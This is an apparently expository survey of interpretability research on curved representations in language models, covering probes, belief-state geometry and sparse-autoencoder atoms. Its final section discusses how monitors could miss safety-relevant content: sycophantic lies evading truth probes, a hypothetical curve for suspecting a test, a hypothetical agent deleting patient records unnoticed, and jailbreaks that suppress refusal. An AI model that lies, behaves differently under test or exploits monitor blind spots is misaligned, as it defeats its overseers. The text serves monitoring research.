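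Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that such probes can succeed even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions for "is in Norway", "is in Kenya" and "is in Chile". A latitude probe can add 62 times the first, 0 times the second and −35 times the third. It will then put every Norwegian town at 62 degrees north, which is roughly right, but the probe learned this geography from the researchers' labels, and nothing in the model relates Norway to Kenya.

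To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the fitting. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right but its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence for a map, since the model could also have labels for regions that don't follow national borders.

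### How far word associations go

The words that appear around a place name also indicate where the place is. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) fitted the same kind of probe to word embeddings like those in which the months form a circle. Places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west have vectors closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue". Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that two places with the same name don't share a vector. The table compares the word and article vectors on places that have an article vector, and lists latitude before longitude.

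| Source of the vectors | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, so a high R² mostly reflects information about which country a place is in. On Garg's measure, where the maximum is 1, the Llama-2 probe closes almost four-fifths of the gap between the averaged word vectors' score and 1, but only about half of the gap between the article vectors' score and 1.

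Llama-2 contains finer information than the table suggests. Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that country labels could predict. New probes then had an R² of about zero, but their correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, which country labels can't explain.

Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack maps. A model could derive a map from word associations. But if a probe can recover rough coordinates from word counts alone, we learn little about what a model does with positions by recovering coordinates from it.

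There is some evidence that models use their representations of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2 7B whose activity follows the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values while the model completed sentences about when a work was written, the predicted decade changed. Modell later found a similar effect in experiments with a curve of release years. To show that a model uses a map, researchers would have to test relations between places. For example, they could shift Oslo's activation southwards and check whether the model puts Oslo nearer to Rome and further from Tromsø.

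### A grid that exists only in the prompt

The manifold steering experiments included a grid of arbitrary words, which avoids the problem of associations learned in training. Park and colleagues (2025) introduced this task in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They found that if the prompt contains a long enough random walk on the grid, the activations for the words rearrange to match the grid, and the model starts to predict neighbouring words.

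When Wurgaft and colleagues used this task with a 5-by-5 grid, the layout bulged like part of a sphere, because a random walk visits the inner points more often than the edges. They fitted a surface with two coordinates to the layout. Changing one coordinate moved the model's predictions up or down within a column, and changing the other moved them sideways. Steering in a straight line made the predictions jump, as it did with the weekdays.

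This is more map-like than anything the city probes showed, because each coordinate has its own effect. But the model's only task was to name a neighbouring word, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could use the grid for anything else, such as planning a route. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) cites a finding by Lepori and colleagues that models sometimes learn a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it.

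### The taxi model's street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find routes through Manhattan, using taxi rides written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as N, NW and E. The most accurate model learned from random walks through the streets, and 99% of its turns were legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those turns, it looked little like Manhattan. The model also did much worse when they forced the taxi into detours. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

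Their method used only the model's outputs, so it runs into Anderson's problem. An illegal turn could come from a bad map, or from a good map and a wrong estimate of the taxi's location. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the model to find out which.

They computed a direction for each of about 4,500 intersections by averaging the activations recorded there, and these directions identified the taxi's current position almost perfectly. To test whether the model uses these directions, they took a taxi that was one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its current intersection, and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that was right for the new position. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they added a random intersection's direction instead, and never when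 they made no edit.

The model also represents streets. The researchers inserted the direction for one intersection and then gave the model a legal move. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most. To choose between legal turns, the model uses what they call a *goal compass*, a circle in activation space that represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi head that way for the next 12 moves, typically to within 18 degrees. Without the compass, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

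Most of the illegal turns happened because the model no longer represented its current intersection correctly. The activation directions for different intersections overlap because they share a small part of the activation space. Late in a long ride, the signal for the current intersection could become weaker than the signal for another one. In Vafa and colleagues' map test, destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the success rate on detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

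A model that has learned a street network may not represent it to scale. In the model Beckmann and colleagues studied, the representations of intersections are closest when they allow the same turns, and physical distance in Manhattan matters less. A linear probe can predict the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, but the researchers say they haven't shown that the model uses this spatial arrangement. Their interventions support something more like a record of which intersections connect, combined with a sense of compass direction.

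Vafa and colleagues' conclusion fits some of the other taxi models better. In one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections. That model never completed a detour, although its internal representation of compass directions still worked.

### Objects in a scene

Tehenan and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace for the positions of objects in a room described in text. They then shifted activations within this subspace, just before the model answered, to change the spatial relation between two objects. In 100 trials per relation, the shift worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and 5 times for "behind".

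"In front" and "behind" are opposite directions along one axis, so a model that read an object's position on that axis should respond to both. The timing also matters, because a shift just before the answer could make the word "above" more likely without moving anything in an internal scene. A stronger test would move one object and ask about its relation to a third object that was not part of the edit.

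In the video model of Mountain Car, steering moved the car smoothly along its track, but the curve for the car's position isn't a faithful map of the track. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the wall at one end and the goal near the other have neighbouring activations because both look distinctive. This probably helps explain why straight-line distances between activations were a poor guide to distances along the track.

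### Probabilities as positions in a triangle

A position in activation space can also represent how likely each of several possibilities is. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory of optimal prediction to work out what layout to expect, then looked for it.

They trained small transformers on the output of *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several states. At each step it outputs a symbol and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. An observer sees only the symbols, and the observer's *belief state* is the list of probabilities that the model is in each state.

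One of their examples has three states, here called A, B and C. In A, the process always outputs 0 and moves to B. In B, it always outputs 1 and moves to C. In C, it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A. If *η* is the current belief and the observer sees symbol *x*, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of outputting *x* while moving from one given state to another.

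Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the state, so each of the three states has probability 1/3, and then sees a 1. State A never outputs 1, so it contributes nothing. State B always outputs 1, so its whole 1/3 moves to C. State C outputs 1 half the time, so 1/6 moves to A. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives 2/3 for C and 1/3 for A.

| Symbols seen | A | B | C | Probability that 0 comes next |
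|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each belief can be plotted in a triangle with corners A, B and C, at the average of the corners weighted by their probabilities. The starting belief is at the centre. The belief after "1, 0" is halfway along the side from A to B, and the belief after "0, 1" is at corner C. A triangle used this way is called a *simplex*. With four states, the simplex would be a tetrahedron.

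Three of the four beliefs in the table give the same prediction for the next symbol, but a good predictor still has to distinguish them. If the next symbol is 0, an observer who had already seen "1, 0" now knows that the process is in B and a 1 must follow, while an observer who had seen "0, 1" knows that it is in A and a 0 must follow.

For another three-state process, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues recovered this fractal from a transformer's 64-number activations with a linear map. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the map's outputs clustered at the centre of the triangle. In a third process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Distances in the model's representation matched distances between these beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between predictions. They had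 to combine the activations from all layers to see this. They didn't test whether the model updates its beliefs by the formula above.

### What lies between the corners

Gupta and colleagues could not find a meaning for the points between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday ring, but probability theory defines what every point in the triangle means. The point halfway between corners A and B means that A and B are equally likely, so the correct prediction there is the average of the predictions at those two corners. A researcher can work out the correct output for any point in this way before testing it. A good predictor also reaches such in-between points when it reads ordinary output from the process, as it does after "1, 0" in the example.

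*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of geometry. In *belief geometry*, each point is a list of probabilities. In *concept geometry*, each point is a value, such as one of the seven weekdays, and the gaps between points needn't have any meaning.

Interventions support this reading of the gaps. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers partly replaced one belief with another in transformers, and the models' predictions fell between those for the two beliefs. By contrast, steering around the weekday ring at an early layer changed the output in steps.

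Ordinary language models can form such beliefs from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six of them sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the belief in the last ten activations, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

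Changing a belief usually also changes the prediction for the next letter, so these edits might work only by changing that prediction. In the three-state example, one could test this by moving the model's belief from the centre of the triangle to corner C, which should change later predictions but not the next one. Balcells and colleagues made edits that preserve the next prediction and detected the edited belief in later layers. They leave open whether this belief affects predictions further ahead.

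In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.2 1B with whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Steering along this curve moved the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 and kept the spread close to the original standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for 700 also brought the mean to 500, but the spread became much too large.

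Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the straight line leaves the region of normal beliefs, but it may instead lead to a reasonable belief that isn't the one the researchers wanted. Someone who thinks the mean is either 300 or 700, with equal probability, would also predict an average of 500, with a standard deviation of about 224. The model's behaviour makes this more plausible, because when the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predictions spread out widely before settling again.

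Most of this evidence comes from artificial sequences. Jerpelea used something closer to ordinary text, having a language model write documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on an invented ring. A small transformer trained on these documents learned to track the active direction. A linear probe on its activations identified that direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

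The average activations for the eight directions also formed a neat ring, but this was misleading because activations just after a switch still carried traces of the previous direction. The previous direction was always a neighbour, so these traces pulled the averages for neighbours together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main axes of variation. A fainter ring remained on other axes. It explained 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order of the directions fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The same problem could affect other studies that average activations over running text.

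In models trained on real text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance, so researchers have to search for them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search that grouped the atoms of a feature dictionary and fitted a simplex to each group. Only one group had support from both the model's predictions and an intervention.

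## What a feature dictionary does to a curved shape

That search had to begin by grouping atoms, because no single atom can represent a whole triangle or ring. A circle is a curved shape simple enough that we can work out what a dictionary does instead.

### Atoms around a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 and place *n* atoms evenly around it, each pointing from the centre to the rim. Suppose that only one atom can be active at a time. To reconstruct a point at an angle θ from the nearest atom, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves an error of sin θ. The worst points lie halfway between two atoms, at an angle of π/*n* from each, so the largest error is

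sin(π/n)

With 7 atoms this is 0.43, and with 20 it is 0.16. Averages over the whole circle look better, with 7 atoms accounting for 94% of the variation and 20 atoms for 99%.

If two atoms can be active at once, the error disappears, because every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring atoms and some mixture of the two reproduces it exactly. Three atoms 120 degrees apart are then enough to reconstruct any point in the plane. They would reconstruct a square or a random scatter of points in that plane just as well, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary has found a circle.

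The sparsity penalty favours using more than three atoms if the dictionary has atoms to spare, because extra atoms reduce the total strength needed. With three atoms, a point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 1 from each, for a total of 2. With 20 atoms, the total is only 1.01.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a dictionary can represent a curved shape:

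- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of atoms spans the flat subspace that contains the shape, and the dictionary uses that same group for every point on it.
- *Shattering*: the atoms divide the shape into separate pieces, with one or very few atoms active on each piece.
- *Dilution*: many atoms with overlapping ranges are active on each piece, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, in which each atom specializes in part of the shape, much as a place cell fires when an animal is in a particular part of a room.

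Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a shape lying in a flat subspace of *k* dimensions if exactly *k* atoms span that subspace, the dictionary reconstructs points on the shape accurately, and the cosine similarity between any two of the atoms stays below 1/(2*k* − 1) in absolute value. For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit is 1/3. For the six-dimensional curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the limit would be 1/11.

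The last condition excludes tiling from the start, because neighbouring atoms in a ring of 20 have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Even three evenly spaced atoms break the limit, because their cosine similarity is −0.5. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealized search for the best atoms. That search allows negative strengths, so two atoms are enough to represent a circle, whereas a real dictionary usually needs three. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about what training will produce.

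Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 shapes they chose, six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation had 128 entries and was the sum of points on four of the shapes, plus a little noise. They trained dictionaries of 512 atoms and allowed between 3 and 25 active atoms. For each shape, they selected the atoms whose directions fitted it best, about as many as the shape had dimensions, and measured how much of the shape those atoms alone could reconstruct.

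The result was best when the dictionary could use about four atoms at once. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. But four active atoms for four shapes average one per shape, which is too few to reconstruct a circle exactly, so even the best of these dictionaries only approximated capture.

The researchers then repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's curves for ages, temperatures, colours and other concepts. They trained five common designs of sparse autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active atoms, on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms each. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more atoms, and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the number of dimensions the shape needed. They conclude that current dictionaries dilute curved shapes. This result is an average over shapes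 and designs, so some individual curves may be diluted less.

In most of the dictionaries, some of the atoms for years responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. An atom that is active in 1963, 1973 and 1983 covers separate years rather than one continuous stretch of the twentieth century. This makes more sense if the model also represents the last digit on its own circle, as GPT-J does with numbers.

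Tiling also makes it harder to steer with a single atom. On the ideal weekday circle, Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Adding Tuesday's atom to Monday at full strength gives (1.62, 0.78), which points halfway between the two days and lies 1.8 times as far from the centre as any day on the circle. To turn Monday into Tuesday, one also has to remove Monday. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with individual atoms often works poorly.

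### Labels for one atom at a time

Automatic labels usually come from a language model that looks for what the passages that most strongly activate an atom have in common. This method is poorly suited to an atom that covers one stretch of a curve, because the passages may share only a quantity that isn't visible in the words.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested existing dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The researchers looked for atoms whose average strength varied most with the number of characters since the last line break. One Llama atom peaked about 62 characters into the line, and a Gemma atom peaked near 69. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 atoms were spread over almost the whole line.

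The word 62 characters into a line may be a noun in one passage and a preposition in the next, so someone who reads the passages without counting characters will find only an accidental resemblance. The automatic labels had much the same flaw, often sounding plausible but missing the atoms' role in tracking position. The researchers found that role only by plotting each atom's strength against the character count, which they could do because they already suspected that the model was counting.

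Together, the atoms preserve the curve. Keeping only the part of the average activations that lay in the span of the selected atoms gave nearly the same curve for Llama and Gemma. The match was worse for GPT-2, which is also poor at predicting line breaks. The match for Llama is not very surprising, since three directions already account for 97% of the variation in its average activations, but it still shows that the dictionary had kept the information missing from the labels.

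A plausible label is weak evidence that the model has learned anything at all. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels for the resulting atoms could still score highly on a standard test of whether a label predicts when its atom is active.

### Regrouping the atoms

If the atoms make sense only together, researchers need a way to tell which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, and found the weekday circle that way. Bhalla and colleagues think similar direction is an unreliable way to group atoms. Atoms on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions, and the few atoms that capture a shape may be almost perpendicular to each other.

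They group atoms by when they are active instead. For each token, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if atom *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. They fit these values with the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of active and inactive atoms a probability proportional to

exp(sum of hᵢsᵢ over all atoms + sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs)

*h*ᵢ reflects how often atom *i* is active overall. The *coupling* *J*ᵢⱼ reflects how strongly atoms *i* and *j* tend to be active together or exclude each other, after controlling for all the other atoms. If a group of atoms captures a shape, its members are active together and their couplings are positive. If the shape has shattered, the atoms for Tuesday and Wednesday exclude each other and their coupling is negative. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings.

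An ordinary correlation can easily miss such exclusion. Suppose the Tuesday and Wednesday atoms are each active on one token in a thousand and never on the same token. Their correlation is only −0.001, because two unrelated atoms that rare would both be active on one token in a million. The Ising model can do better by using other atoms as context, such as one that is active for any day of the week.

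Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping atoms, using the three most relevant atoms for each of colours, weekdays and temperatures. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one atom is active when another is, but similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not. However, the test covered only nine atoms, which the researchers had picked using labelled examples.

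Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to a whole dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, without labels. It grouped atoms that were strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively. These included groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which the researchers had already studied with labelled texts. They also found a curve they hadn't known about, which they describe as *epistemic uncertainty*. It tracks how much measurement error or imprecision there is in a scientific context. This uncertainty belongs to what the text describes and may differ from the model's confidence in its own answers. They present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then have to test by changing activations.

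The method produces clear groups for captured and shattered shapes but not for diluted ones, where it is most needed. The researchers found dilution in Llama's dictionaries, and they describe this kind of regrouping as "a workaround, not a solution".

### Tools that look for shapes directly

Other tools search the activations for shapes without using a dictionary of single directions. They differ in how much a researcher must know beforehand.

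Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, ask for the most. The researcher labels each text with a value *y*, such as a date, and supplies a list of candidate shapes. Each candidate specifies how far apart any two values should be. On a circle, dates separated by a fraction δ of a year, counted the shorter way round, should be 2 sin(πδ) apart, so the distance between dates half a year apart is 2. If the values form separate clusters, any two different values are equally far apart. For each candidate, the method looks for a matrix *W* that makes the following quantity small when added up over all pairs of activations:

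(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

Here *d* is the distance that the candidate shape specifies. The researchers then check which candidate best predicts distances between activations they left out of the fitting.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven candidate shapes on prompts about when people did things. Dates usually fitted a circle best, and lengths of time fitted a line with a logarithmic scale. When the prompt ended by asking who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead. The shapes' scores were often so close that the researchers had to resample their data 500 times to choose the best fit. The method also can't discover a shape that isn't among the candidates.

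Adding random noise to the subspace found for dates also made the model's answers worse, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but not that it uses the circle, because noise would do similar damage if the dates were at unrelated points in the same few dimensions.

Modell's probe for smooth functions also needs labelled values, but it doesn't need a list of shapes. Modell applied it to places in the United States as well as to release years. Modell rotated the functions it found in Llama 2 7B to make them easier to interpret, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. The best function was easier to recover than latitude or longitude. A probe for coordinates alone would have missed the functions that pick out states.

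The method assumes that the concept's contribution adds to the rest of the activation and that the concept is independent of everything else the text is about. These are strong statistical assumptions, and release years probably violate the second, since a song's year is related to its genre. Modell also expects that the largest models might require tens of thousands of labelled examples. In the steering experiment with release years, Modell multiplied the estimated contribution of the year by 100 before adding it to the activation. The model still answered with a year in most cases, but its response to such a large change is weak evidence of how it normally uses the curve.

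No labels are necessary for the method that Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, propose. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, each unit's strength depends on a single weighted sum of the activation. In a *bilinear autoencoder*, each unit multiplies two weighted sums:

f(x) = (l·x)(r·x)

Combinations of these products can describe a curve as one object. If *a* and *b* are coordinates in a plane, one unit can compute *a* × *a* and another *b* × *b*. The sum *a*² + *b*² equals 1 at every point on the unit circle and nowhere else. Researchers can read such formulas off the autoencoder's weights without collecting any passages. Dooms and Gauderis, for example, found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different senses of "new".

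This method assumes that quadratic formulas can pick out the shapes that matter. A product of two weighted sums doesn't change when every entry of *x* changes sign, so the units give opposite points the same value. On a ring of months centred on zero, they couldn't distinguish January from July. Finding a shape this way also doesn't show whether the model uses it, and Dooms and Gauderis call their work an initial step. Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers don't need labels either, but they find only the flat subspace containing a shape.

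### Why dictionaries differ between training runs

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain quite different atoms. If Bhalla and colleagues are right that this happens partly because a tiling can be rotated freely, much of the apparent disagreement is harmless, and researchers should compare the shapes that groups of atoms cover.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the disagreement by training 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting values. They counted an atom as reappearing in another dictionary if its cosine similarity with some atom there was at least 0.7. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable atoms mattered little for reconstruction, and their labels tended to be about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.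 With much longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

Although the unstable atoms didn't reappear individually, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the atoms' directions vary between runs but stay within a shared region. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had directions of their own and 20 shared a single plane. The atoms for the 80 almost always reappeared, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

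This resembles Bhalla and colleagues' explanation, but the region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The unstable atoms occupy about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, and the stable ones occupy about 80%. A region that size could contain many small curves or none. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable atom arises this way.

For their own evidence, Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries of different designs. The atoms pointed in different directions, but the dictionaries' patterns of activity matched closely for texts from a single curve, such as the weekdays. So different sets of atoms can preserve the same geometry. But as they point out, any dictionary that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their geometry somehow, so some agreement was to be expected.

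Gerasimov and colleagues' count would not classify an evenly tiled ring as unstable. Its cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If a second dictionary placed its seven weekday atoms halfway between those of the first, each would still be within 26 degrees of an atom in the first dictionary, and all seven would count as reappearing.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that atoms in crowded regions of dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70m were more stable than other atoms. This is harder to reconcile with the explanation. They had expected these atoms to be less stable, because crowded regions leave room to rotate. They measured crowding as an atom's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This measure alone separated stable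 from unstable atoms with a score of 0.82, where chance is 0.5.

The matches in crowded regions could have been due to chance, with another atom happening to point nearly the same way. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched atoms were active. Among the most crowded atoms, the typical correlation between matched atoms' activity was 0.95. Atoms from two tilings at different angles should agree less, since each would cover a slightly different stretch of the curve. The result counts against the idea that crowded regions are generally free to rotate. It doesn't settle the matter for curves, because the researchers didn't check which crowded atoms tile a curve.

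Some of the disagreement between dictionaries has simpler causes, such as limited training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data. For one design on the model Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its atoms closely matched an atom in the other dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. As on the circle, dictionaries could reconstruct activations well without agreeing on the atoms, but here training on more data increased the agreement.

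The design of the dictionary also greatly affects how many atoms are unstable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, which fixed the number of active atoms at 64, 10% were unstable. When they used a penalty on total strength instead, with about as many atoms active on average, only 0.3% were unstable. The second design reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variation compared with 89%. Both designs learned from the same GPT-2 activations, and so the same curves, which means curvature can explain at most part of the instability.

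## Could safety-relevant content be missed?

Spreading a curve over dozens of dictionary atoms does little harm if the curve tracks the length of a line, but it would matter more if the curve tracked whether a model is lying or how strongly it suspects it is being tested. Researchers have studied such properties mostly with linear tools, which do fail, sometimes badly. The question is whether they fail because of the format in which the model represents these properties.

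### Four ways to overlook content

A probe can find only the property in its labels, so it may miss content that nobody thought to label. For example, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The probes did little better than chance on *sycophantic* lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on both sycophantic lies and other falsehoods could detect both, so the activations did contain the information that the first probes missed.

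A dictionary may also split the content among many atoms. Suppose a model represents the probability that it is in a test as a position on a curve, and twenty atoms each cover one stretch of it. The atom near 100% might be labeled "evaluations", but the atom near 40% would be active on passages with no visible feature in common, so someone searching the labels would miss it. The closest real case is the curve for scientific uncertainty that Bhalla and colleagues found by regrouping atoms, but that curve has no obvious bearing on safety.

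Sometimes the label is wrong. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for atoms that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best atoms responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team noticed this and corrected the data. If they had labeled the atom "harmless intent" and built a filter on it, the filter would have detected question marks rather than intent.

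Finally, content may lie in a relation between activations at different positions. In another hypothetical case, an agent's instructions say that server A holds patient records and server B holds test data, and its next command will delete "the first one". The danger depends on which server the activation at "one" matches, but a monitor that reads each position separately might detect only deletion and servers. Mallory points out that attention heads can use such relations. The propositional probes that pair names with countries rely on a similar match.

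Researchers can ask the wrong questions or use the wrong labels with any format. Split shapes and relations between positions add a separate risk, because the arrangement itself could hide safety-relevant content.

### Refusal

Refusal is a convenient first case because it is easy to see in a model's answers. Researchers usually look for it in the model's activations by subtracting the average on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction controls refusal in chat models (recounted in *Minionese*, 2026). Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

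Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that many directions can do this. Instead of averaging activations, they trained a direction to meet two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests. They then searched for whole *cones* of such directions, which have the form

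r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the *b*'s are perpendicular and none of the λ's is negative. With two *b*'s, the cone contains every direction in the quarter-turn between them. The researchers found cones of several dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

This richer description made interventions more precise. Removing the averaged direction lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and using a trained direction instead reduced that drop by 40% on average. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions aren't always independent, since a change along one can affect the other in later layers. But these experiments tested control of the model, so they don't show that a cone would detect refusals in new texts better than a single direction. A cone also lies in a flat subspace, so linear probes can read a position in it.

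One direction can control a behaviour without describing it fully. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes and refusals to answer incomplete questions. The directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details.

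The differences mattered more when the researchers removed a direction. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. A feature dictionary helped to explain both results, because some of its atoms were active in many kinds of refusal and others only in particular kinds.

A monitor that reads only refusal could still miss a harmful request. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for harmfulness at the request and a separate one for refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) removed the refusal, but the model still represented the request as harmful. Here too, a linear reader can find the content if it reads the direction for harmfulness.

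The geometry may also differ between models, because it depends on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions.

### Truth and deception

Researchers often score a probe for lies by how often it ranks a random lie above a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5.

Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a fictional world, or ethically. Probes trained on one kind of statement scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four. They scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did equally badly when the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the user's expectations. A probe trained on statements from this pretend-dishonest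 setting scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it mostly ranked them backwards.

A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, so the failures came from the choice of direction. Ying and colleagues could predict the failures almost perfectly by comparing the probes' weights *a* and *b* with a modified cosine similarity:

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ describes how much the test activations vary in each direction. Suppose *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (1, 3), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first entry but only 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine similarity is 0.32, so the probes look very different. The modified similarity is 0.96, because the probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which hardly varies. Across pairs of sets, the modified measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for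 the ordinary one.

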